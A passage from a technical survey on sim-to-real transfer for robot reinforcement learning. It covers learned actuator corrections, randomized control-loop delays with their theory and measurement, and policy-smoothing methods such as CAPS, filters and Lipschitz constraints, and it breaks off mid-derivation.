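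On the complete robot, a policy trained with the correction threw a 100 g ball about 20 m, slightly further than in simulation. But during development, fast movements broke two of the arm's links and bent another, and the team had to reinforce the arm. The simulator had no model of structural strength, so even accurate torques did not stop the policy from learning motions that the arm could not withstand.

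### Correcting the commands of a whole robot

*ASAP* (2025) applies a similar correction to a humanoid, but to the policy's commands instead of the torques. Its delta-action model is a network that adds a small change, Δa, to each action recorded on the real robot:

next state = simulator(state, a + Δa)

The researchers train the network with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the simulated body reproduces the recorded positions, rotations and speeds, and penalizing large or abrupt corrections. They can then continue training the policy in the corrected simulator. If the actions are target angles, a correction Δa changes the torque by Kp Δa. With ANYmal's gain of 50 N m/rad, for example, a correction of 0.04 rad could represent 2 N m lost to friction.

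Such a correction can compensate for errors in the simulated masses and ground contact as well as in the motor model. This is useful when the cause of a mismatch is unknown, but the correction may fail if the robot moves to a different floor. It can also require motion-capture cameras to record the body's position.

*Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (Dao and Fern, 2026) removed the need for cameras. Two walks that start almost identically soon drift apart, so comparing them moment by moment can show large differences even when the simulator is good. Dao and Fern therefore ignore timing. They sort all of a joint's simulated angles from smallest to largest, do the same with the real angles, and average the differences between matching entries. If the simulated knee is always bent 0.1 rad more than the real one, the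 result is 0.1 rad. They repeat this for joint speeds and policy actions, scale the results and add them up. A search program then adjusts the simulator to reduce the total.

They tested this first between two simulators, with one standing in for the real robot. When they changed only joint friction and armature inertia, fitting those constants worked nearly as well as training directly on the altered robot. Neither a delta-action network nor one that corrected torques improved on the original policy. When they added a virtual spring to one knee, fitting the constants made the policy much worse, while both networks improved it. A learned correction therefore seems most useful when the joint contains something the simulator's equations leave out. When the equations only have the wrong constants, the network is harder to fit and offers no benefit.

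The spring test favoured the torque correction, so they used that on a real Unitree Go2 quadruped. Its networks were tiny, with about 100 weights per joint, and 64 runs of four seconds each provided all the data. In the harder of two tests, the Go2 walked on its hind legs. The researchers measured by hand, to within about 5 cm, where it stopped. Their measurements give these distances from the intended stopping point:

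| Command for four seconds | Before correction (m) | After correction (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward at 0.5 m/s | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| Backward at 0.5 m/s | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Sideways at 0.5 m/s (+y) | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Sideways at 0.5 m/s (−y) | 1.30 | 0.20 |
| Turning on the spot (+) | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Turning on the spot (−) | 0.03 | 0.29 |

Five of the six commands improved, most of them by a wide margin, though turning in one direction got worse.

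The method failed on Digit, a humanoid that fell whenever its policy tried to walk backwards. The recordings contained no successful backward steps, and the search found no correction that reproduced the real falls, so retraining led to the same failure. This is a serious limitation for robots with badly modelled motors. The ANYmal policy trained on ideal motors in 2019, for example, fell before completing one step, so it would have provided almost no useful data. Hwangbo and colleagues avoided the problem by recording data from a simple controller that already worked.

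### Robots driven by artificial muscles

The strongest case for learning an actuator model may be PAMY2, a four-jointed robot arm that moves by inflating pairs of artificial muscles instead of using motors. The muscles pull on the joints through tendons. Their force depends on their recent movement, and friction in the tendons changes with the arm's pose. Schneider, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks*, recorded 2,500 random two-second movements, about 1.4 hours in total. They trained a network to predict joint torques from the history of joint angles and muscle commands.

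PAMY2 has no torque sensors, so they judged each predicted torque by where it moved the simulated arm. The equations of motion relate the two errors:

position error = Δt² M⁻¹ × torque error

Here Δt is the time step and M describes the arm's inertia. In a 2 ms step, a torque error of 1 N m shifts the angle of a single joint by 0.00004 rad if its inertia is 0.1 kg m², and by ten times as much if its inertia is a tenth of that. Training on position therefore puts the most weight on the torque errors that disturb the motion most. Because the formula is known, the researchers could calculate how to adjust the network without the trial and error that Fey and colleagues needed.

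Their network had 6% less position error after one step, and 32% less after one second, than one trained on torques calculated from the arm's motion. A physical model with 37 fitted parameters was substantially less accurate, as was the method of Fey and colleagues, even after a search over 200 settings. But that method was designed for motors with PD controllers, where the target angle is a good indication of the joint's real position, unlike a muscle command.

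Schneider and colleagues also found a way to use closely spaced readings. They suspected that such readings cause overfitting because neighbouring values are almost identical, so they gave the network each reading's difference from the current value instead. With this change, short gaps between readings worked best in their tests. Short gaps may also help with the fast oscillations that the 2019 network could not detect.

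Policies trained entirely in simulation then worked on the real arm. It reached target positions, swung a ball on a string into a cup and returned table tennis balls. The more accurate network gave a clear advantage over the torque-trained one only in table tennis, where a small error in the racket's position can send the ball far off course.

The experiments also tested what happens when a policy goes outside the data the network was trained on. When the researchers cut the penalty on changes in the muscle command to a fifth of its original value, the policies became jittery and did worse on the real arm in all three tasks. They attribute this to the network having been trained on fairly smooth movements, which made it unreliable for jerky ones. Jittery commands can also cause problems on a real machine for other reasons, so the test does not isolate the effect of the network's errors.

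The researchers also trained five networks from different random starting points. Their predictions tend to be similar where there is plenty of data and to differ where there is little. The simulator used one network at random at each step, so a policy could not rely on the errors of a single network. The reward also included a penalty that grew as the networks' predictions diverged. With the full data set, this helped in table tennis but had mixed effects on the other tasks. With less than about 33 minutes of data, success at reaching targets fell, but it fell less with five networks than with one.

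A learned model can also go out of date. PAMY2's tendons stretch and its 3D-printed parts slowly deform, so Schneider and colleagues have to record new data and retrain the networks regularly.

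## The case for training with random delays

The delay in a robot's control loop can change from one command to the next. On Minitaur, for example, it typically varied between 15 and 19 ms. New firmware or another program on the same processor can shift it further, and a worn joint may respond more slowly than a new one. If no single value is right, a policy should train on a range of delays. Latency injection does this by adding a delay, usually a random one, to the commands or sensor readings in simulation. It takes a few lines of code and needs no recordings of the joint.

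Observation delay is the time before a measurement reaches the policy, and action delay is the time before a command takes effect. Jitter is the variation in either delay from step to step. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains why simulators tend to omit all three. Many simulators stop the physics until the policy returns an action, so the policy's computation takes no simulated time, whereas a real robot keeps moving while its computer works.

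### Why the latest reading is not enough

Reinforcement learning theory usually treats a task as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, so a policy that sees the current state needs no memory. Delay breaks this assumption. Suppose readings from a joint with an inertia of 0.1 kg m² arrive 20 ms late, and the latest one shows the joint at rest. If the motor has applied +10 N m since that reading was taken, the joint is now turning at 2 rad/s. If it has applied −10 N m, the joint is turning at the same speed in the other direction. The policy would need to apply opposite corrections in these two cases, even though it receives the same reading.

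The missing information is the list of commands that the policy has sent in the meantime. Adding them to the state restores the Markov property:

x = (s_{t−d}, a_{t−d}, …, a_{t−1})

Here d is the delay in steps, s_{t−d} is the newest state that has reached the policy, and the remaining entries are the d commands sent since that state.

This idea is older than learned robot controllers. *Markov Decision Processes with State-Information Lag*, a technical note from 1972, dealt with a one-step delay. The thesis *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) credits Dimitri Bertsekas with the result for action delays, in 1987, and Altman and Nain with the result for observation delays. Altman and Nain's paper, *Closed-loop control with delayed information* (1992), was written with high-speed data networks in mind, where a controller learns queue lengths late. *Markov decision processes with delays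 and asynchronous cost collection* (Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht, 2003) covered random delays as well as constant ones. According to *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (2022), Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht also showed that action and observation delays are equivalent when the delay is constant. For random delays, *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (2020) requires the list to cover the longest possible total of the two delays.

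With two possible actions and a delay of ten steps, the enlarged state space has 1,024 states for every original state. Walsh, Nouri and colleagues (2007) proved in *Planning and Learning in Environments with Delayed Feedback* that this exponential growth is sometimes unavoidable and that planning under a constant delay is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works in every case. The growth matters less for a neural network, which does not list every state. For a robot with twelve joints, each extra step of delay adds twelve inputs to the network.

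Walsh and colleagues also proposed using the list to estimate the current state by starting from the last observed state and simulating the effect of each command sent since. If the motion is fully predictable, this estimate is exact, and the best policy for the task without delay is also the best one with it. A walking robot's motion is only partly predictable. If something pushed the robot within the last 20 ms, the simulation can't account for it, so even an ideal policy performs worse with delay than without it.

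### Policies with and without memory

When the delay is random, the policy also has to work out how old its readings are, which it can do if it has a history of commands and readings. For example, if it moved a target 40 ms ago and the first reading to show movement arrived 15 ms ago, the total delay is 25 ms.

A policy that receives only the latest reading must use one rule that is safe at every delay. For the frictionless PD-controlled joint analysed earlier, if the longest delay doubles, keeping the same phase margin requires half the damping gain and a quarter of the stiffness, and the joint takes twice as long to respond. Shorter delays don't destabilize such a joint, so only the longest delay limits how fast it can respond. A policy with memory could respond quickly whenever the delay turned out to be short.

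*Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (Weddington, Ölveczky and Baccus, 2026) compared policies with and without memory for Mini Pupper 2, a $300 quadruped whose cheap motors respond 76 ms late. An LSTM, which has memory, learned a stable gait directly. A network without memory learned one only when the researchers raised the delay, the penalties and the size of its actions in stages. In simulation, the researchers then delayed the joint readings by up to another 320 ms. The LSTM's commands kept a steady rhythm of 5.3 Hz, while the other network's rhythm varied between 6.6 and 7.5 Hz and its leg movements shrank.

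The comparison put the network without memory at an unnecessary disadvantage. Its inputs included only the previous action, but 76 ms is nearly four policy steps, so it lacked most of the commands it needed according to the theory. The result also does not show that the LSTM estimated the delay. The LSTM had learned an internal rhythm that hardly needed joint readings, and it made the real robot walk without them, using only measurements of the body's tilt and rotation. Memory alone was not sufficient, since a GRU and a transformer, which also had access to past inputs, failed to learn the task.

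### Adding delay to a simulator

A typical implementation keeps one buffer of past readings and one of past commands:

1. At the start of each episode, draw an observation delay and an action delay, and fill the buffers with the starting pose.
2. At every physics step, store the current reading.
3. When the policy is due to act, give it the reading from one observation delay ago.
4. Store the policy's new command with the time at which it will take effect.
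5. At every physics step, give the joint the newest command whose time has come.

The delay may not be a whole number of physics steps. *QuadKAN* (2025), which describes a quadruped controller, then interpolates between stored readings, as in the Minitaur study:

reading = (1 − α) s_{t−k} + α s_{t−k−1}

Here k is the number of whole steps in the delay and α is the remaining fraction of a step. With 5 ms steps and a delay of 12 ms, k is 2 and α is 0.4. Averaging doesn't suit commands, because a real joint holds each target until the next one arrives. Averaging two targets would give the simulated joint smoother commands than the real one gets.

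Drawing the delay once per episode suits causes of delay that stay the same during a run, such as firmware, but computer load changes faster. *Curriculum-Based Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Jumping* (2024) handles both by drawing a base delay for each episode and adding up to 5 ms of jitter in either direction at each step.

Redrawing the whole delay at every step can put commands in the wrong order. Suppose one command has a delay of 25 ms and the next, sent 20 ms later, has none. The newer command takes effect first, and 5 ms later a simple queue would replace it with the older one. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* avoids this by discarding outdated actions and observations.

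*RoboPSer* (2026) trains a robot hand to spin a pen. Its default settings use one random total delay and split it randomly between commands and readings at each control step. This fits the theory, in which the total is what matters to the policy. But it also matters which controller receives the late readings. In *Feedback Control For Cassie With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a simulated two-legged robot walked well when readings were 5 ms late but quickly fell when they were 10 ms late. That delay also affected the PD controllers at the joints, which on many real robots read their own sensors with very little delay. A simulator that applies the whole communication delay to these controllers makes the task harder than it is on those robots.

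Cameras are usually slower than joint sensors, so they need their own buffer. *Vision-Guided Quadrupedal Locomotion in the Wild with Multi-Modal Delay Randomization* (2021) reports that randomizing the delays of different sensors helped a quadruped in simulation and in reality.

### Delays of 0 to 25 ms with a 50 Hz policy

Take a simulator that runs at 200 Hz and a policy that runs at 50 Hz. Each physics step lasts 5 ms, and each policy command normally covers four of them. At the start of an episode, the simulator draws an action delay of 0 to 5 physics steps. The table shows which command the joint follows during the four physics steps after the policy has acted:

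| Delay | Steps under the command before last | Steps under the last command | Steps under the new command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 ms | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 ms | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 ms | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 20 ms | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 25 ms | 1 | 3 | 0 |

On average, the new command controls the joint for only 42% of the interval. The policy's inputs must include its last two commands, since both can still affect the joint. *KiRAS* (2026) uses the same time step with delays of 0 to 15 ms for the small quadruped Solo-8. With these delays, every command takes effect before the policy sends the next, so one past command is enough.

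The table also shows why random delay discourages chattering. Suppose a policy reverses a full-strength push at every step, which an ideal motor would follow perfectly. With a 10 ms delay, the pushes in the two halves of each interval cancel out. With 20 ms, the joint receives the exact opposite of the commanded push. Averaged over the six delays, it receives 8% of the commanded push, in the wrong direction. Delay barely affects a leg swinging at 2 Hz, because the average of 12.5 ms is only 2.5% of its cycle. Training can therefore still reward slow movements without reliably rewarding fast switching.

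A fixed delay offers less protection than a random one. If the delay were always 20 ms, a policy could learn to send each push one step early and chatter as before. A policy with memory could, in principle, do the same if the delay changed only between episodes, which is a reason to add jitter within each episode.

### How engineers measure the delay

The simplest way to measure the delay is to time the response to a sudden command, as on Minitaur. In *Booster Gym*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) moved a joint target on the Booster T1 humanoid by 0.1 rad, and the joint's reading first changed 9 to 12 ms later. Computing the policy's action took less than 1 ms, so most of the delay came from other parts of the system.

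Such a test measures the round-trip delay but can't separate its two parts, because a late reading and a late movement look the same. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) separates them by filming a marker on the robot during a repeating motion. Comparing the phases of the command, the marker and the joint reading gave 15.3 ms from command to movement and 26.4 ms from movement to reading. Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, instead played the same finger movements on a real robot hand and a simulated one, then found the time shifts for commands, joint readings and camera images that best aligned the two.

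Inertia also makes a joint respond late, and a test with a single movement can confuse this with true delay. Measuring at many frequencies separates them. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms*, did this for a quadruped whose legs move through parallel linkages. They drove a motor with a mixture of sine waves from 0.1 to 100 Hz, divided the measured speed by the torque at each frequency, and fitted

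G(jω) = e^(−jωT) / (J jω + B)

where J is the inertia, B the damping and T the delay. Damping mainly sets the size of the response at low frequencies, and inertia sets how fast it shrinks at high ones. The delay does not change the size at all and appears only as phase lag. The fit gave an inertia of 0.0162 kg m², damping of 0.0972 N m s/rad and a delay of 3.0 ms. These values imply the following lags:

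| Frequency | Lag from inertia and damping | Lag from delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 46° | 1° |
| 10 Hz | 85° | 11° |
| 50 Hz | 89° | 54° |
| 100 Hz | 89° | 108° |

Inertia and damping never cause more than 90 degrees of lag, while the lag from delay grows in proportion to frequency. Between 50 and 100 Hz, the lag increases by 54 degrees, almost all of it from delay. Dividing 54 degrees by 360 and then by the 50 Hz difference in frequency gives a delay of 3 ms.

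Hong and colleagues then added this delay to their simulator as one physics step. They used it in every version they compared, so their results do not show how much simulating the delay helped the robot walk.

### The ranges that researchers choose

Some teams have published both a measured delay and the range they used in training:

| Robot | Measured delay (ms) | Delay in training (ms) |
|---|---|---|
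| Minitaur | 15–19 | 0–40 |
| Booster T1 | 9–12 | 0–20 |
| Mini Pupper 2 | 76 | 66–86 |

The delay ranges for Minitaur and the T1 run from zero to about twice the measured latency. Mini Pupper 2 has a narrow range around its measured latency. *Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation* (2026) also bases a narrow range on its drone's measured latency, using 30 to 40 ms, and keeps each sampled delay constant for a whole flight.

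Other ranges differ widely. *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* (2026) uses 0 to 10 ms, while *Learning Asynchronous Upper-body Task-space Trajectory Tracking Policy for Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses 0 to 40 ms. Part of this difference may reflect real hardware, since measured delays range from a few milliseconds to 76 ms. But a range copied from another robot's training code can easily exclude the actual delay of the robot being trained.

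### Tests with and without delay

Several teams report that training with simulated delay was essential on their hardware, but most give no figures. *Hand-Eye Autonomous Delivery* (2025) reports that its walking controller needed simulated delay to stop a Unitree G1 humanoid from jittering. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) lists many randomized properties for the two-legged robot Bolt, but calls only joint friction and actuator delay indispensable. The improvement on the Booster K1 is better documented. The robot stopped shaking after further training with delays of up to 40 ms, but three other changes were made at the same time.

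The G1 team found that drawing the delay at random in every simulated environment made training difficult. They gave half of the environments a constant delay of one step and the other half none, which sped up training and still prevented the jitter. The policy ran at 30 Hz, so a full policy step would be 33 ms. Splitting the environments this way is still a kind of random delay, with only two possible values, and it suggests that a policy may not need training on every value in between.

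The Minitaur tests suggest that randomly pushing a simulated robot is no substitute for simulating delay. For its humanoid controller, *HiLo* (2025) used random joint forces to represent many modelling errors at once, but still added action delay because the forces did not account for late responses.

How much delay matters depends on the gait. *LoComposition* (2026) compares two quadruped policies trained without delay. One always kept a foot on the ground, while the other was in the air 22 to 26% of the time. The airborne policy handled harder terrain in simulation but transferred worse to the real robot. Adding a 20 ms action delay in simulation nearly tripled its speed error and raised the other policy's by 37%. Because the delay was tested only in simulation, it is a likely but unproven explanation for the worse transfer. *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal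 Locomotion Control* (2024) likewise describes delay as a significant part of the gap between simulation and reality for jumping and running.

Random delay does not fix every late response. In the series elastic joints that Hwangbo and colleagues studied, larger changes take longer, so randomly drawn delays might cover the right values but would occur at the wrong moments. Random delay also does not fix errors in simulated contact. In *RoboPSer*, policies that could see the pen failed in all 50 trials of each of ten tasks when transferred directly to the real hand. They failed even though the simulator included measured delays and some of them had trained with random camera delays.

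### The cost of a wide range

The main objection to random delays is that they make a policy slow and cautious. The calculation for a joint without memory supports this. If the real delay never exceeds 12 ms, as measured on the T1, but training includes delays up to 20 ms, a fixed PD rule designed for 20 ms has 36% of the stiffness of one designed for 12 ms and responds 1.7 times more slowly. For Minitaur, designing for 40 ms instead of 19 ms leaves 23% of the stiffness.

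Experiments show a similar trade-off, but they vary many properties together. Tan and colleagues randomized ten properties, including latency and the time between control steps. In simulation, the resulting Minitaur policies performed more consistently across conditions but received less reward on average. Randomization also narrowed the gap between simulated and real performance. In the best group, which combined randomization with a small set of inputs, all nine runs on the real robot covered more than three metres without a fall.

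The usual reply is to measure the delay and randomize only a little around it. This should hurt performance less, since the policy isn't trained on delays that never occur. But a range can also be too narrow. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* compares three sets of randomization ranges for a humanoid. The typical error in forward speed was 0.27 m/s with the wide set, 0.20 m/s with the middle set and 0.35 m/s with the narrow set. The sets also covered parameters other than delay, so the result doesn't show how wide a delay range should be, but it suggests that narrower isn't always better.

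Measurements of jitter give a more principled way to choose the width of the range. The two delays in *Toward Real-Time VLAs* add up to 41.7 ms, with reported variations of 5.4 and 6.2 ms. If these are standard deviations and the two delays vary independently, the total has a standard deviation of 8.2 ms, and a range of two standard deviations on either side runs from about 25 to 58 ms. This excludes the short delays that a range starting at zero would include, but its upper end is well above the average, so a policy without memory would still have to be fairly cautious. It could respond faster only if the real system had less jitter. On a robot with little jitter, a range may be unnecessary. The ANYmal policies of Bjelonic and colleagues, for example, walked after training in a simulator with a single fitted delay of 7.5 ms.

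## The case for smoothing the policy

Motor models, actuator networks and random delays all make the simulated joint more like the real one, while smoothing methods change the policy. A policy that can't change its commands abruptly can't chatter, whichever motor it controls, so the designer doesn't need to measure the motor.

These methods can prevent damage to hardware. Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, trained a policy to swing up a pendulum attached to a motorized cart. The policy worked in simulation, but on the real cart it twice switched the motor between nearly −10 and +10 V in under 0.05 seconds. The cart slipped as it changed direction, its plastic wheel broke, and the researchers stopped the experiment after about two seconds. The reward already included a small penalty on the squared command.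 They then trained a new policy with a filter on its commands and gradually increasing randomization of the physical parameters. In every experiment, the new policy swung the pendulum high enough for a separate balancing controller to take over. They changed several things at once, but they consider the filter critical for protecting the equipment.

### Four places to add smoothness

The most common method is a penalty in the reward:

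reward = task reward − w‖a_t − a_{t−1}‖²

Here a_t is the command at step t and w is a weight. The learning algorithm receives only the resulting number, so it must find by trial and error which changes to the policy reduce the penalty.

A designer can instead add a similar term to the training loss, the quantity that the algorithm minimizes when it adjusts the network:

loss = usual loss + λ‖π(s_t) − π(s_{t+1})‖²

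Here π(s) is the policy's command in state s, and λ is a weight. The training program can calculate exactly how this term depends on every network parameter, so it needs no trial and error.

Another approach limits how sensitive the network is to its inputs:

‖π(s₁) − π(s₂)‖ ≤ K‖s₁ − s₂‖

A policy is Lipschitz continuous if its output changes by at most a constant K times the change in its input. If K is 2, a sensor error of 0.01 rad can shift the command by at most 0.02.

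Finally, a filter can smooth the commands after they leave the network:

a_filtered,t = β a_filtered,t−1 + (1 − β) a_t

With β at 0.8, a command that alternates between −1 and 1 at every step shrinks to a ninth of its size. Slow commands keep nearly their full size but arrive about four steps late, or 80 ms for a policy running at 50 Hz.

### CAPS and the Neuroflight drone

The best-known loss terms came out of trouble with a racing drone. Neuroflight, a system from Boston University, trained networks in simulation to set the drone's four motors so that it turned at the rates its pilot requested. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *How to Train your Quadrotor*, describe its reward, which had five terms. One penalized sudden changes:

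r = −100 × (largest change in any motor command since the last step)

The commands ranged from 0 to 1, so swinging a motor across its full range incurred a 100-point penalty. Another term added up to 1,000 points per step for staying within an error threshold at low power. At half power it added 500, so a policy could gain more than it lost by making sudden changes that kept the drone within the threshold.

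On the real drone, the motor commands oscillated most strongly at about 330 Hz, and the motors overheated. Only one of dozens of trained controllers was controllable in flight.

The same group then developed Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS). In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020), they add two terms to the training loss:

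L_T = ‖π(s_t) − π(s_{t+1})‖

L_S = ‖π(s_t) − π(s̄_t)‖

The temporal term, L_T, penalizes the difference between the commands for two successive states, which discourages jumps as the robot moves. The spatial term, L_S, penalizes the difference between the command for a state and the command for an altered copy of that state, s̄_t, made by adding random noise about as large as the expected sensor error. This discourages jumps caused by noise or an inaccurate simulator.

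Mysore and colleagues first tested CAPS on a task with no motor, delay or noise. The policy receives the gap between a point and its goal on a line, and its command sets how far the point moves, so the best command equals the gap. Policies trained with the standard algorithms instead acted almost like a two-way switch, which kept the point jumping back and forth around the goal. Mysore and colleagues suspect that the policies got stuck in this behavior early in training. With CAPS, the commands came much closer to matching the gap. Because the task has no motor to exploit, the switching seen without CAPS is consistent with He and colleagues' finding that the learning algorithm itself can cause constant switching.

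To measure smoothness on harder tasks, they break the command signal into its frequencies and calculate

Sm = (2 / (n f_s)) Σ M_i f_i

where M_i is the amplitude at frequency f_i, n is the number of frequencies and f_s is the sampling rate. A 100 Hz oscillation adds ten times as much to the score as a 10 Hz oscillation of the same size, so lower scores are smoother. Looking only for the strongest frequency would miss much of the problem, because networks often spread their jitter over many frequencies. Scores from different tasks are not necessarily comparable.

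CAPS lowered the score in all 16 combinations of four simulated tasks and four learning algorithms. The reward rose with every algorithm on the four-legged "ant", but fell with three of the four on a pendulum task, where the smoother policies reached the goal more slowly.

The flights on the real drone showed a larger trade-off:

| Controller | Error in turning rate (deg/s) | Current (A) | Smoothness score (×1,000) |
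|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional (PID) | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.40 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.30 |
| Temporal term only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
| Spatial term only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| CAPS | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

Compared with Neuroflight, CAPS reduced the current by 79% and increased the error by 79%. Mysore and colleagues consider an error below 10 deg/s acceptable for flight. A pilot who cared mainly about accuracy would still choose the conventional PID controller, which is a PD controller with an added term for accumulated error. The PID controller tracked the pilot's commands almost twice as accurately as CAPS, at about a third of Neuroflight's current.

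CAPS was more reliable than Neuroflight, since all ten networks trained with CAPS could fly. But the researchers had also replaced Neuroflight's complicated reward with a much simpler one, so the loss terms may not account for all of the improvement. Neuroflight's roughness was already visible in simulation, where its smoothness score (higher is rougher) was eleven times that of the PID controller.

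*How to Train your Quadrotor* shows that a better reward can make control smoother without CAPS. The group redesigned the reward, the policy's inputs and the simulated pilot commands. The new controllers had an average error of 4.2 deg/s, and their strongest oscillation fell to about 130 Hz, with a much smaller amplitude. They used less power and tracked better than a tuned PID controller, so a smooth controller can also be accurate. The failure of Neuroflight's reward is therefore weak evidence against reward penalties in general.

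### Filters before and after training

A policy trained without a filter learns to act as if its commands take effect immediately, so adding a filter afterward can make the system overshoot or oscillate, even though it seems simpler than retraining. In the point-tracking task, the ideal policy closes the whole gap in one step. Adding the filter above with β at 0.8 makes the point overshoot the goal by 48% of the original gap before it settles. If the filter instead averages the last six commands, a gap of 1 becomes −0.91, then +1.07, and the swings keep growing.

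Mysore and colleagues saw the same range of outcomes when they added filters to a trained network on this task. Two kinds of filter caused slight overshoot and oscillation, and a third caused a complete loss of control. They had tuned all the filters to work well with a PID controller.

The cause is the delay a filter adds. Averaging the last w commands delays them by (w − 1)/2 steps. *ZAPS-DA* (2026) calculates that smoothing a driving policy's steering with a 17-step window would delay it by eight steps, or 0.8 seconds at 10 commands a second. It instead trains a second network to produce the smoothed commands directly. In tests, that network's steering had a median delay of zero, but the delay was within one step in only about half of the episodes.

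Adding a filter after training does not always cause problems. *Heavy Metal Acrobatics* (2026) describes policies that make a skid-steer loader, a compact construction vehicle, balance on two wheels and perform other stunts. One policy worked on the real machine without a filter, and adding a filter with β = 0.8 improved its behaviour. A machine that heavy may respond slowly enough to tolerate the extra lag.

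A safer approach is to include the filter in the simulator, so that the policy learns to allow for it. The policy then needs inputs that determine what the filter will do next, just as a policy with delayed commands needs the commands that have not yet taken effect. For the simple filter above, the last filtered command is enough. Mysore and colleagues found that training with a filter but no history could fail completely. Adding the history worked on simple tasks, but they could not make it work on the drone.

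Researchers have had more success with legged robots. *Multi-expert learning of adaptive legged locomotion* (2020) describes a walking robot trained with a 5 Hz low-pass filter on its commands to imitate the limited bandwidth of real motors. The robot trots at 1.67 Hz. A first-order filter with a 5 Hz cutoff keeps 95% of the amplitude of a movement at the trotting frequency and delays it by about 31 ms, but it keeps only 20% of the amplitude of an oscillation at 25 Hz. If the same filter runs on the real robot, its motors rarely receive commands too fast to follow, so an ideal motor model becomes a better approximation.

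*Robust and Versatile Bipedal Jumping Control through Reinforcement Learning* (2023) combines a filter with a long history. Its policy runs at 33 Hz and receives the last four steps in detail and a record of the past two seconds, which is long enough to cover a whole jump. The quadruped in *Curriculum-Based Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Jumping* also jumps with a 5 Hz filter and a history of readings and commands. *Mechanical Intelligence-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Humanoids with Parallel Actuation* uses a history and a second-order filter for the humanoid BRUCE. A second-order filter reduces rapid changes in the commands more sharply than a first-order one.

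These robots show that the approach can work, but few of the studies compare training with and without the filter. *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* makes this comparison for a 4 Hz filter on a policy for jumping in place. Without the filter, the policy still learned to jump, but it jittered and earned a lower return. A larger smoothness penalty could replace the filter, but too large a penalty may teach the robot to stand still. The researchers use both the filter and a smoothness penalty because the filter smooths only the commands, and the robot as a whole can still oscillate.

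### Limits on the network's sensitivity

A filter reduces jitter after the network has produced it. Much of that jitter begins as small errors in the sensor readings, which a very sensitive network turns into large changes in its commands. Spectral normalization limits this amplification in the network itself. The method, described in *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025), divides each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, the most the matrix can stretch an input. If three layers could each stretch an input fourfold, the network could amplify a sensor error 64 times. After the division, it can't amplify the error at all, provided the functions between the layers don't either.

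Lipschitz-constrained policies (LCP) use a penalty instead. The humanoid controller in *DAMP* (2026) adds this term to its training loss:

L = E[‖∇_s log π(a|s)‖²]

Here π(a|s) is the probability of command a in state s, ∇_s measures how quickly its logarithm changes with the state, and E is an average over recorded states and commands. For a Gaussian policy with one command and a fixed spread σ, the penalty for each state simplifies to

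(slope of the average command)² / σ²

Halving the slope therefore cuts the penalty to a quarter. Doubling the spread would do the same but leave the average command just as sensitive to noise. Robots usually run on the average command after training, so a designer who uses this penalty should also check the spread.

According to *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026), researchers have used LCP on humanoids mainly to reduce oscillation. But a single limit for every situation can make a robot too slow to react when it stumbles. An alternative called L2C2 compares the policy's commands only for states close to each recorded movement, with a range that depends on how far the state changed in one step. It often produced little smoothing in practice. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*,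 found three faults in its design:

- It was meant to weight the closest test states most heavily, but with many inputs almost every test state counted as far away. With 48 inputs, the average distance would be 98% of the maximum.
- Its measure of the difference between two commands had an upper limit, so it gave the network almost no signal where the commands differed most.
- It averaged over all the data, and so gave no priority to the worst jumps.

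Their new version rescales the distances, uses a measure without an upper limit and gives more weight to the worst cases. They then used it to train a Unitree Go2 quadruped, keeping the usual smoothness penalties in the reward. Over ten trials on the real robot, its joints moved more smoothly and did less mechanical work, with no significant loss of accuracy in following speed commands. In a video demonstration with sudden changes of direction, the robot fell when running the policy trained without the new term but kept walking with the policy trained with it.

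The new term also made the Go2 follow speed commands less accurately partway through training. On the simulated ant, where the reward depends on speed, stronger smoothing lowered the return. LCP smoothed less consistently in the paper's simulations and even caused jitter in one task with sensor noise. The paper attributes this to LCP accounting only for extremely small changes in the state, whereas real noise moves the readings further.

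### Smoothing along the robot's path

The spatial term in CAPS also restricts the policy in directions the robot never moves in. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this unnecessarily limits useful actions, and that the temporal term can also do the spatial term's job.

Suppose a robot can reach the same next state from two different states, u and v. The temporal term pulls the commands at u and v towards the command at that next state, so it also pulls them towards each other. For a fixed next state, let D be the average squared difference between the earlier commands and the command at the next state. It has two parts:

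D = (variance of the earlier commands) + (their mean − next command)²

The average squared difference between two earlier commands, drawn independently, is exactly twice their variance. The variance can't exceed D, so after averaging over all next states,

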